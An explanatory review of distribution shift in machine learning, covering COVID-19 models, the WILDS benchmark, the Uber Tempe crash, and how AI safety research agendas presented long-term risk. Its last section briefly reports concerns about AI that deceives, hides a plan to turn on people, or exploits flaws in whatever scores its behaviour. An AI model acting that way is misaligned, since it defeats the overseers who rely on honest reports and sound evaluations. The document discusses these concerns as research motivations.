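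A high risk of bias means that a model's reported accuracy is probably too high, but it does not show that the model fails. Wynants and colleagues found that a few models performed adequately, including ISARIC4C Deterioration. The most common faults were too few patients (67% of the 606) and poor or incomplete evaluation (56%). Neither fault is distribution shift, although evaluating a model at only one hospital can hide shift. Among the studies at low risk of bias, the C index (the same as the AUC for yes-or-no outcomes) ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 when researchers developed a model and from 0.56 to 0.78 when they tested an existing one on other data. Shift may explain some of that difference, but so may overfitting, and the two ranges do not cover the same set of models.

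Later writers have sometimes given shortcuts more of the blame. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes them as a major reason no clinically viable imaging models had appeared a year into the pandemic. Roberts's own list of reasons begins with bias in small datasets and the variability of large international ones, and also includes the difficulty of prognosis and the need for clinicians and data analysts to work together. Many of these papers would have been unusable even with better methods for handling shift.

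### Shopping and fraud in spring 2020

Models built before the pandemic had a different problem. Their training data could be sound and still describe habits that people had since dropped or, in the case of the sepsis alarm, fever patterns that had since changed. External validation in 2019 would not have caught this, because the pandemic changed the other sites at the same time.

Most of the well-known commercial examples come from one article by Will Heaven in MIT Technology Review in May 2020. According to the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, pandemic products filled the top ten Amazon searches in several countries in less than a week at the end of February. This is a measured change in customer behavior, not in model performance.

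The effects on models are less certain. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training*, another summary of the article, reports that Featurespace, a fraud-detection firm, revised its models because sudden demand for power tools and gardening supplies used to trigger alerts. Robitzki, writing for Futurism, also describes an investment tool that rates companies by the tone of the news and was thrown off when nearly all the news turned gloomy. These accounts don't give error rates from before and after, the number of honest customers whose payments were blocked, or an estimate of losses. The Amazon example may not be a failure, because its recommendations seemed to move towards sellers who shipped their own goods, which was sensible while Amazon's warehouses were overloaded.

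In the Featurespace case, the obvious repair, correcting for label shift, would make the problem worse. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 payments are fraudulent, that 20 of these are large orders for power tools, and that 80 honest customers place similar orders. An alert on such orders is right 20 times in 100. In spring the honest orders rise tenfold to 800, while the fraudulent ones stay at 20. The alert is now right 20 times in 820, or about 2%. The relation between a tool order and fraud has changed, so this is concept shift. An analyst who assumed label shift would see 820 alerts instead of 100, apply the correction described earlier and conclude that 3.7% of payments were fraudulent, when the true figure was still 0.1%.

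Many of the people quoted also had a commercial interest. Rajeev Sharma of Pactera Edge, an AI consulting firm, called the pandemic "a perfect trigger to build better machine-learning models". A commentary published by the World Economic Forum (2020) a week after the article treated the breakdowns as a well-known limitation of AI systems, namely that "they do not handle novel situations well". Distribution shift is very likely the main cause of these failures, since so little else changed so fast. It is much harder to say how serious they were, and at least one firm dealt with them by updating its models.

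### Wildlife cameras

Biologists use motion-activated cameras, known as camera traps, to monitor animals. Each camera stays in one place, so all its images share a background. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used this to measure how well a network recognizes familiar animals in an unfamiliar place. They chose 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 57,868 images, and trained on images from ten of them. For the test at known locations, they trained on even days and tested on odd ones. Nine other cameras supplied the test at new locations. These are the shares of animals that the network got wrong:

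| Input | Known locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The error rate more than doubled with both full and cropped images. Cropping out most of the background cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the background was part of the problem. But cropping also makes the animal larger in the frame, which may explain some of the improvement. A large gap remained, so lighting and camera angle probably mattered too. Beery's team thought label shift probably did not explain the result, because the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets.

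More data of the same kind helped little. Using all the available images per camera instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on cropped images at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Increasing the number of training cameras from two to ten also made little difference there, though the researchers expected a much larger number to help. They estimated that the network needed about 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at a new location as it did with 500 at a known one. Finding an animal was easier than identifying its species, and a detection program that could use a whole burst of images instead of one scored about 85% at both known and new locations.

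Even the 19% figure understates the errors a biologist could expect from a network trained in spring and used at the same camera in autumn. Beery and colleagues split the images into odd and even days, which fall in the same season, because a split by date brought further problems as the vegetation and the animals changed. Researchers are still working on the problems caused by changes over time and between locations. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) divides each camera's images into successive periods, and *WildIng* (2026) combines Beery's images with others from the African savanna to study shift between regions.

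The cameras were in real use, but the network was not, because biologists sorted the images by hand. Nobody was harmed, and mislabelled bobcats would at worst have distorted a wildlife count. The experiment gives much better evidence about the cause than the commercial cases do, because the location changed while the region and the species stayed the same.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a detailed timeline.

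The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her movement, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then delayed braking for a second, and it did not brake hard afterwards because Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds.

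According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to watch the road and the driving system. The agency also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Arizona's insufficient oversight contributed, as did Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's driving system was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and its system avoided a collision in 17.

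Distribution shift does not appear among these causes. The investigators described the system's "functional limitations" and noted that its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Press coverage gave the software a larger role. Fortune (2019) reported the changing labels and the missing allowance for jaywalkers on 6 November, about two weeks before the NTSB adopted its finding about the operator.

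Describing the crash as distribution shift is therefore a later interpretation. It has some merit, since people rarely wheel bicycles across a dark road away from a crossing, and an unfamiliar input might well produce unstable labels from a classifier. However, Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, so the location was familiar. Engineers had also decided to discard the tracking history and to leave emergency braking to a human. A more robust classifier might have saved Herzberg, but according to the investigators, an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

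### Does it matter that the COVID-19 models stayed in the laboratory?

The only proven death among these cases is thus weak evidence for distribution-shift research, and the strongest evidence about shift comes from models that no patient depended on. Critics can fairly object that the pandemic's best-known medical examples are not failures in use. The AI Incident Database lists Roberts's review as an incident, although it is a review of research papers. The Allen School (2021), the computer science department where DeGrave worked, was more careful and wrote that shortcuts "could lead to diagnostic errors if deployed in clinical settings". However, about four in ten of the new prognostic models that Wynants's team reviewed came in a form that doctors could use, such as a web calculator, so some may have reached patients without this being recorded in the literature.

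Defenders of these examples reply that the examples show what would have happened. The evidence supports this well as a prediction about accuracy. The X-ray networks lost much of their performance on new data, and the true loss could be larger, because even the external test took its positive and negative images from separate sources. Many of the remaining cues would disappear in a single hospital that uses the same machines for everyone.

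The reply is weaker as a prediction about hospitals, because it assumes they would have adopted the networks without checking them. At the time, laboratory tests were the standard way to diagnose COVID-19, and reviewers were already warning against such models. The assumption is a guess, though not an absurd one, since hundreds of hospitals had installed a sepsis alarm that later did badly in an independent test. The X-ray study is also a better argument for careful data collection and testing than for new training methods, since it showed that one popular method could not have worked on the data people were using.

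| Case | In use or research only | Harm shown | Part played by shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray networks of DeGrave and colleagues | Research only | No | Main cause of the drop, through spurious correlations |
| Imaging models reviewed by Roberts and colleagues | Research only | No | One of several faults |
| Prognostic models reviewed by Wynants and colleagues | Mostly research; about 40% of new models available as tools | No | One of several possible causes |
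| Shopping and fraud models, spring 2020 | In use | Reported by firms, not measured | Probably the main cause |
| Wildlife camera network | Research only, on images from working cameras | No | Main cause |
| Uber test car in Tempe | On public roads, as a test | Yes, one death | At most one of several causes, and not one the investigators named |

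## How did machine learning papers turn these failures into a research programme?

Reports of misread X-rays and mislabelled wildlife gave machine learning researchers a reason to study distribution shift, but not the shared data, fixed task and score they needed to compare methods. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) provided these in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways, with code to run them and public leaderboards. They hoped that a common benchmark would speed up research, as earlier ones had in language understanding.

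Koh and colleagues justify WILDS by the needs of present-day users. Hospitals want models that work on patients from institutions outside the training data, and the paper cites the chest X-ray study by Zech's team. Biologists want models that work with newly installed cameras, and it cites the wildlife study by Beery, a co-author of WILDS. The introduction also mentions systems that do worse for under-represented groups of people. It does not mention advanced AI or existential risk, although one of the project's funders was Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose causes include reducing existential risk from AI.

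That omission is weak evidence of what the researchers believed. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They found that 68% mentioned no societal need, 17% named one without explaining how the work connected to it, and only 4% made a rigorous case for the connection. They also found that 98% did not mention possible harm from the work. The papers mostly appealed to what other researchers valued, such as performance (96%) and generalization (89%).

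The sample covers only the most cited papers and ends in 2019, so it is a rough guide to 2020. But it suggests that a paper about hospitals was already more concrete about its purpose than most, and that its authors could probably have published it without mentioning hospitals. Because the field seldom discussed risk of any kind, few readers would have noticed that a paper left out long-term risk.

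### New places and neglected groups

Many earlier tests of robustness used artificial shifts. Researchers recoloured handwritten digits, for example, or trained a network on cartoons and tested it on photographs. Koh and colleagues considered these tests useful but incomplete. They cited a method that made a model more robust on a standard set of images but consistently less robust on satellite images.

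WILDS divides its data into domains, such as hospitals, cameras or countries. If P_d is the distribution of the data from domain d, and q_d is the share of the data that comes from it, the training distribution is the mixture

p_train = Σ q_d P_d

and the test distribution is a mixture with different shares. The benchmark has two settings. In domain generalization, the test domains are new, which means that their share of the training data was zero. A model trained at three hospitals and tested at another is an example. In subpopulation shift, the training data include every test domain, but the proportions change, and the usual score is the model's performance on the group it serves worst.

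The choice of score matters greatly in subpopulation shift. Suppose a filter for abusive comments misclassifies 40% of the comments that mention a religious minority and 5% of all others. If 2% of comments mention the minority, a developer who looks at the average error will see only 5.7% and probably be satisfied, even though the worst-group error is 40%.

Some WILDS datasets combine the settings. In the satellite dataset, a model learns to recognize 62 types of building and land use from images taken before 2013. The test uses images from 2016 onwards, and the score is the model's accuracy in the region of the world where it is least accurate.

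Koh's team chose datasets by three criteria. The shift had to cause a large drop in performance. The task had to be realistic, which the team judged with experts in each field. The training data had to offer what the team calls leverage, meaning enough variety, with domain labels, that a method could in principle learn to handle a new domain.

### How large were the drops?

The table shows four of the ten datasets. The first two columns of figures are for ordinary training, which minimizes average error, and the rest are for three specialized methods on the shifted data. Higher figures are better throughout.

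| Task and shift | Measure | Familiar data | Shifted data | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals, new cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Land use by satellite, later years | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Abusive comments, worst group | Accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

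The hospital images are patches of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals, with ten slides from each. The team trained on three hospitals, used a fourth to choose settings, and tested on the fifth, which they picked because its images looked the most distinctive. Accuracy was 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The fourth hospital's score is inflated because the team stopped training when that score was highest. Even so, the drop at a typical new hospital could well be smaller than 23 points.

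A model may also do worse in a new place because the cases there are harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which is difficult to count where it grows densely, even for a model trained on that field. A fair comparison therefore tests two models on the same data from the new place, one trained with other data from that place and one trained without it. For the hospital task, the team moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so distribution shift must have caused much of the drop. Training on a little local data may also be an easy remedy, since one slide raised accuracy by 12 points while none of the three specialized methods improved it.

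The size of the camera-trap drop depends on the measure. Macro F1 fell by 16 points, while the share of photographs that the model classified correctly fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Macro F1 gives each species a score that penalizes both missed animals and false identifications, then averages those scores, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. The team had a good reason to prefer it, since conservationists care most about rare animals, but readers could mistake the 16 points for an increase in the share of misread photographs.

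### Specialized methods against ordinary training

The three specialized methods use the domain labels in different ways. CORAL penalizes a network if the features it computes have different means and covariances in different domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain, in the hope that such features reflect causes rather than spurious correlations. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces the average error with the error in the worst domain:

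minimize over f: max over d of R̂_d(f)

where R̂_d(f) is the average error of the model f on the training data from domain d.

On the hospital and satellite tasks, all three methods did worse than ordinary training. CORAL did slightly better on the camera traps. The only clear improvement was on the abusive comments, where Group DRO raised the worst-group score from 56% to 70%, still far below the 92% average. A method can give more weight to the neglected groups in that dataset because they appear in the training data, whereas a new hospital does not.

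Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, at Facebook, had reached a similar result earlier that year in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Its opening paragraph also lists failures of self-driving cars and of medical models at new health centres, and cites the press article on Google's eye-screening system in Thailand. They compared ordinary training with eight specialized methods on seven image datasets, repeated everything three times with new random choices, and trained 45,900 networks in all. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in unfamiliar domains, and the best specialized method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three procedures they tried for choosing a model's settings.

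Earlier papers had reported larger gains, partly because they compared new methods with weak versions of ordinary training. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, tuned it carefully and varied the training images with random crops and colour changes, ordinary training beat the best published results on four standard datasets. The way earlier papers chose their settings may also have inflated the gains. Developers should not tune a model on the new domain, because in practice they have no labels from it, but some papers did not explain how they had tuned theirs. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed limited tuning on the new domain, scores rose by about two points, which was more than the gap between the methods and ordinary training.

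This result does not rule out specialized methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that each method assumes a different property stays constant across domains, so its success depends on whether the assumption suits the problem. They also doubted their own choice of datasets. Their introduction mentions hospitals, but none of the seven datasets was medical, and several tested abilities that few people need, such as recognizing cartoons after training on photographs. They proposed scans from different hospitals and driving in different cities as better tests. WILDS included a hospital task later the same year, and the specialized methods failed on that as well.

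A narrower solution already existed for the tumour images. Hospitals stain tissue in slightly different colours, and Koh and colleagues cite work that closed the gap on a version of the same data by varying the colours of the training images. Of their two leaderboards for this dataset, the one for general-purpose methods bars colour-specific techniques and pretrained models, because either would make it hard to tell whether a new training method had helped. That rule makes sense for comparing methods, but a hospital with this problem would have no reason to wait for a general method. Researchers had begun to pursue a separate question, whether a single training method could handle many kinds of shift.

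### Real shifts that caused little or no drop

An appendix to WILDS describes five datasets with real shifts that Koh's team examined but left out of the benchmark. In one, models had to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses or traffic lights, appeared in a driving image. A model trained in New York was 87.9% accurate there and 86.9% in California. A model trained on a mixture of day and night images did slightly better on night images (89.7%) than on the mixture (87.1%). Other researchers had found that models draw boxes around objects less accurately at night, so the same shift can matter for one task and not for another.

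Models trained on old product reviews also did better on newer ones than one might expect. A model trained on Amazon reviews up to 2013 scored at most 1.1 points lower at predicting the star ratings of reviews from 2014 to 2018 than a model trained on those later years. On Yelp, the largest loss was about three points.

The Yelp data also show how chance can look like a failure. Accuracy averaged 71.5% but was only 56.0% for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. With 25 reviews per person, chance alone would put that reviewer at 60.1%, so it explains most of the difference. WILDS does include an Amazon dataset that is also scored at the tenth percentile, where accuracy was 53.8% against an average of 71.9%. Some of that 18-point gap is presumably chance too, though how much depends on the number of reviews per user.

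In a dataset of police stops in New York, a model predicted whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. With the threshold set to find 60% of all weapons, 36% of the white pedestrians it flagged were armed, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians. Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of the stops, and a model trained only on Black pedestrians did no better for them (13.1%), so neglect of this group in training does not seem to explain the gap. Koh and colleagues, who oppose the stop-and-frisk policy, suspect that biased policing made the records noisier for some groups, a flaw that better methods for handling shift would not repair.

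The fifth dataset, on where proteins bind to DNA in different cell types, did show a gap. For one protein, average precision fell from 68.3 to 45.0 on liver cells. The team excluded the dataset because results varied too much between cell types and training was unstable.

All ten WILDS datasets show a drop in performance because the team required one. This is a reasonable way to choose test material, since no method can close a gap that does not exist, and the paper states the requirement openly. But it means WILDS cannot show how often shift does damage. Ten accepted datasets and five rejected ones do not give a rate either, because neither group is a random sample. The systematic review of radiology algorithms, most of which did worse on outside data, is much better evidence of how often shift does damage, at least for one branch of medicine. The WILDS abstract claims only that shifts "can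 substantially degrade" accuracy, which the results support, but they do not show that a model is generally unsafe wherever its data have changed.

The leverage requirement narrowed the selection further. Koh and colleagues note that many shifts in medicine are concept shifts, and a model may not be able to learn from past data how to handle an abrupt one. If the pandemic trouble with Michigan's sepsis alarm was such a shift, it would have been a poor choice for a benchmark. Privacy law also keeps many hospital records out of public datasets. WILDS therefore represents the hospital failures mainly with the kind that is easiest to study, in which the images look different but the diagnosis means the same thing.

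### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, which suggests that spurious correlations in the data do not fully explain these failures. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The procedure returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily, although they may behave differently in use.

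A small example shows how. Suppose two measurements, a and b, are always equal in the training data, and the correct answer is equal to both. Then every model of the form

f(a, b) = w·a + (1 − w)·b

is perfect on the training data and on any test set from the same source, whatever the value of w. Now suppose that only a is really connected to the answer, and that a new machine always records b as zero. The model's output becomes w·a. It is still perfect if w = 1 and useless if w = 0, and no score from the original hospital could have distinguished the two.

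Underspecification differs from the case of the pneumonia detector, which could raise its test score by using the hospital as a cue. When a task is underspecified, a model that works better in new settings can score just as well on the test, but nothing in the training procedure selects it. Choosing that model may therefore involve no loss of accuracy on familiar data, but developers need some further test or constraint to find it.

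D'Amour's team trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease from the Thai study, changing only the random numbers that started the last stage of training. They tested the copies on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on these images than on the standard test, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), although the new camera supplied only 287 images. Two copies whose probabilities were about equally reliable on familiar cameras also differed in reliability on the new one. In a similar test on skin conditions, the copies differed more than expected on one of four skin types, but this evidence was weaker and the team called it exploratory.

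The effect is clearer in a larger experiment with everyday photographs. Fifty copies of a standard network averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, 24 times as large. A developer who picked one of the fifty by its ordinary test score would in effect be picking at random for performance on pixelated images. A hospital that carefully tests one model therefore learns less than it would hope about a retrained copy, even if the developer changed nothing else.

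Koh and colleagues looked for underspecification in WILDS and mostly did not find it. Excluding two datasets where the score depends on small groups, results varied between runs by an average of 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on familiar data. They suggest that training on several domains may have reduced the problem. Variation was larger in the tumour task, where ten runs had a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the fifth hospital, though they also varied by 5.2 points on familiar hospitals. Underspecification does cause failures, but how much it matters seems to differ between datasets.

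### After large pretrained models

Shortly after WILDS appeared, researchers began building on very large pretrained models instead of training a network for each task. CLIP, a 2021 model trained on captioned images, can classify images without further training (zero-shot use). Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* that CLIP models handle distribution shift better than models trained directly on a single dataset.

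Zero-shot use did not solve the WILDS tasks, however. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model that takes both images and text. Without further training, it scored 51% on the tumour images, 5% on the camera traps and 16% on the satellite images. After fine-tuning (further training on data for the task), it scored 95%, 91% and 73%. The model probably did poorly without fine-tuning because tissue slides and night-time animal photographs are rare in the general data that such models learn from. These scores may not be comparable with those from 2020, because the tests may have differed.

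*Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports results on the benchmark's own measures for VDPG, an earlier method built on CLIP. VDPG was 93.2% accurate on the unseen hospital, the same as ordinary training achieved on familiar hospitals in 2020. Compared with ordinary training in 2020, it was no better on the camera traps, where it scored 30.1, and about five points better in the worst satellite region, where it scored 37.8%. The paper's own method improved the camera-trap score by 2.1 or 5.1 points, depending on the size of the CLIP model. Both methods adapt to each new place using a few images from it, which is easier than the original task. With that help, the hospital gap has largely closed, but progress on the camera traps and satellite images has been slower.

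*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise found the camera-trap and satellite data hard for methods based on CLIP. Training on a few examples of each species made these methods better at classifying familiar animals but worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. Much stronger models than CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 now exist, so these scores don't show the limits of current AI.

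Pretrained models also changed the research question. Fine-tuning CLIP usually makes it more accurate on familiar data but often less accurate under shift, so many researchers now try to preserve a model's existing robustness instead of creating it. Morelli and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which a person can interpret, and found that only 19% of the original features survived ordinary fine-tuning. Their method penalizes the model for activating features that the original did not use for the same image, so the model learns the new task mainly by reweighting the old features.

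Researchers still use the WILDS benchmark, now with newer methods than those it first tested. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) uses its camera-trap and satellite data to compare ways of fine-tuning CLIP. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) adds the hospital data, to test whether a model's confidence scores stay reliable under shift. *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026) moves far from the benchmark's original purpose by using its images to train image generators.

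It is less clear whether papers still open with hospitals. Morelli's introduction starts with CLIP's loss of robustness and mentions no patients or clinics. The 2025 paper on calibration describes the difference between hospitals in an appendix about the data. A move away from hospital examples would make sense, since researchers no longer need a hospital failure to justify work on an established benchmark, but two papers are too few to show a trend. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) covers far more papers than Birhane's team could read by hand, but it analyses only their abstracts and leaves introductions for future work.

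In *Foundational values for foundation models*, Baxter and Germani (2026) found that medical imaging researchers give detailed reasons both for using large pretrained models and for avoiding them.

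## Why did safety researchers leave long-term risk out of the argument?

Most machine learning papers that open with a hospital example don't explain why they chose it, but two AI safety research agendas do explain their choice of examples. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) both tried to interest ordinary machine learning researchers in safety, and both relied mainly on harm from systems that existed or soon would. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman worked on both.

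Dario Amodei, first author of the 2016 paper and now head of Anthropic, left long-term risk out because he thought researchers would learn more from systems they could test. Dan Hendrycks, first author of the 2021 paper, left it out because he thought many readers would dismiss a paper that discussed existential risk.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Amodei and colleagues acknowledged long-term risk but chose not to base their argument on it. Their first paragraph mentions concerns about "the longer-term implications of powerful AI" and cites Bostrom's book on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A later section describes two institutes that study the subject. The researchers wrote that public discussion of AI accidents had dwelt on superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, but that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents".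 They thought such scenarios could make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

The paper credits earlier informal posts on safety by two of its authors, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, with inspiring parts of it. Steinhardt had published an essay in 2015 on the long-term and short-term challenges of making AI safe, and Christiano had written a series on AI control. The paper also describes its approach as useful against "potential risks, both short- and long-term".

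The main example of distribution shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a fictional cleaning robot. The robot learns its job on factory floors, then uses the same harsh chemicals in an office or tries to wash a pet with soap. The medical example takes up only half a sentence, in which a classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with such confidence that no human checks it. In the next sentence, an AI agent overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently believes that a region is short of electricity. Both examples involve the same fault, but the stakes are much higher for the power grid.

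Both examples involve misplaced confidence as well as error. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that often does well on unfamiliar data and detects when it is doing badly, so that it can act cautiously or request human input. The Thai eye-screening system partly met the second requirement by rejecting blurred photographs.

The wrong diagnosis was hypothetical. The well-known hospital cases came later, so the argument for research on distribution shift did not yet depend on them in 2016. Amodei did have real failures in mind. In an interview, he told Seth Baum, the director of an institute on catastrophic risk, that he had seen speech recognizers do almost as well as people on clear, unaccented American speech but terribly on accents or background noise (Conn, *Transcript*, 2016). He also mentioned Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas, and attributed this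 partly to training photographs that showed mostly white people.

Amodei told Baum that he had read Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, and found them thought-provoking. He accepted that extreme scenarios might arise one day, but he wanted researchers to work for now on scenarios close to existing systems, because there they could test an idea, see which part of it was wrong and try again. When he called his difference with people who worked on long-term safety "tactical", he was talking about how to make scientific progress. He also said that the problems the paper described could lead to Bostrom's scenarios if they occurred in a system more powerful than people.

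Persuasion was part of the reason. In a conversation among Anthropic's founders years later, one co-author described the paper as "almost a kind of political project" at a time when many people did not take safety seriously. The aim was to list problems that researchers would accept as reasonable and to recruit credible authors from several institutions. The speaker had talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, to build support for publishing it. Hindsight may have made the plan seem more deliberate than it was, but the account fits the mood of 2016. Conn watched four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticed how often speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

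Olah took a similar line in the paper's launch post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and said it was essential to ground concerns in real machine learning research. Amodei said the reception was better than he had expected. Even Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, praised the researchers for asking the right questions. Amodei thought Etzioni's earlier doubts had been largely about vagueness, since nobody had told researchers what they could work on. If vagueness was the main obstacle, a list of testable problems removed it, and nobody had to hide a motive.

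### What Unsolved Problems left implicit

Hendrycks and colleagues begin with medical settings, roads and command centres, where unsafe systems "may result in needless loss of life". Their section on robustness covers rare, extreme events. One example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements, set off a feedback loop and erased a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. Another is a stop sign that a self-driving car may encounter on a T-shirt, on the side of a bus or upside down in a traffic officer's hand.

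In the same section, Hendrycks and colleagues cite COVID-19, along with the 2008 financial crisis, as an event that people handled badly, not as a cause of model failure. They conclude that AI will need to cope with rare events better than humans do. This goal is much more demanding than the one the hospital cases support, since a sepsis alarm that adjusted to the pandemic as well as an experienced nurse would have been good enough at Michigan.

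The paper defines safety research as having an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", and alignment is one of its four main headings. A careful reader could tell that the authors cared about distant and unlikely dangers, but not that existential risk was among their reasons for choosing these problems.

Hendrycks supplied that reason in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, which covers research on alignment. The authors had avoided the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work) so as not to alienate readers. To prevent "needless dismissiveness", they had kept existential risks implicit, hinted at them, or written of "permanent catastrophe". Hendrycks added that he would have enjoyed discussing those risks at length. He then went through the problems and explained how each one related to existential risk:

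| Research problem | Reason in the paper | Reason in the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and extreme events | Unusual stop signs can cause crashes, and trading systems can make a market collapse | A powerful system in a new situation could start pursuing the wrong thing |
| Detecting anomalies | Operators of hazardous systems need warnings, and new kinds of misuse look unfamiliar | Detectors could reveal deceptive AI, rogue AI or engineered microbes |
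| Honest models | People who monitor a model need an accurate picture of it | An honest model could not easily hide a plan to turn on people later |
| Resistance to attack | Criminals can alter malware to get past a detector | A powerful AI could exploit flaws in whatever system scores its behaviour |

The two sets of reasons overlap a little. Hendrycks noted that the paper makes the connection in the last row, and its discussion of misuse already mentions research on new weapons. But for rare events, the kind of problem closest to distribution shift, a reader would have pictured a car and a stop sign, while Hendrycks was also picturing a powerful system out of control.

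He was equally frank about how the paper presented "inner optimization", in which a system develops an objective of its own during training. Some alignment researchers worry about this possibility. The paper approached it through systems theory because its authors expected that motivation to convince more people.

In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author made the point again in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts for people already concerned about existential risk. They wrote that much of the academic audience for *Unsolved Problems* would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, and then presented many of the same problems in those terms. By then machine learning researchers were becoming more comfortable with the word "safety" because they associated it with reliability and uncertainty, which were respectable subjects, but many still regarded talk of superintelligence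 as science fiction. The evidence for these attitudes is mostly the impressions of people who wanted to change the field, and they may have misjudged what their colleagues would have tolerated.

### Making the long-term case openly

Some researchers wrote openly about long-term risk before doing so became more accepted. Critch and Krueger (2020) named the subject in the title of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* and asked how technical research could support humanity's survival.

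Hendrycks also dropped the indirect approach in 2022. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, he and Mazeika wrote that much AI safety research aims to reduce existential risk, and cited *Unsolved Problems* in support. They now used the pandemic to justify discussing existential risk at all, since it showed that people should not ignore rare but severe risks. That is a fair reason to examine unlikely disasters, but it does not indicate how likely an AI disaster is. For that, they cited estimates of existential risk from AI, some of them single-digit percentages over the next century.

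The open version of the argument also gives a different answer to the question of how reliable is reliable enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in nines. If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 patients. Going from two nines to three cuts its errors from 100 to 10, which spares 90 patients. The next nine spares nine more, and the one after that about one. At some point the clinic would do better to spend its money on something else.

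If the failure is a catastrophe that would end civilization, with a constant chance of 1 in 1,000 each year, the average wait for it is 1,000 years. One more nine of reliability makes the chance 1 in 10,000 and the average wait 10,000 years, and another makes the wait 100,000 years, so each nine adds more years than the one before. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this model simplistic, and it applies only to reliability against the catastrophe itself, so a pneumonia detector with five nines would not lengthen the wait. Still, the model gives a reason for reliability work that the hospital argument leaves out. Someone who fears a permanent catastrophe has a reason to keep improving reliability after errors become rare, when someone working for the sake of patients could reasonably stop.

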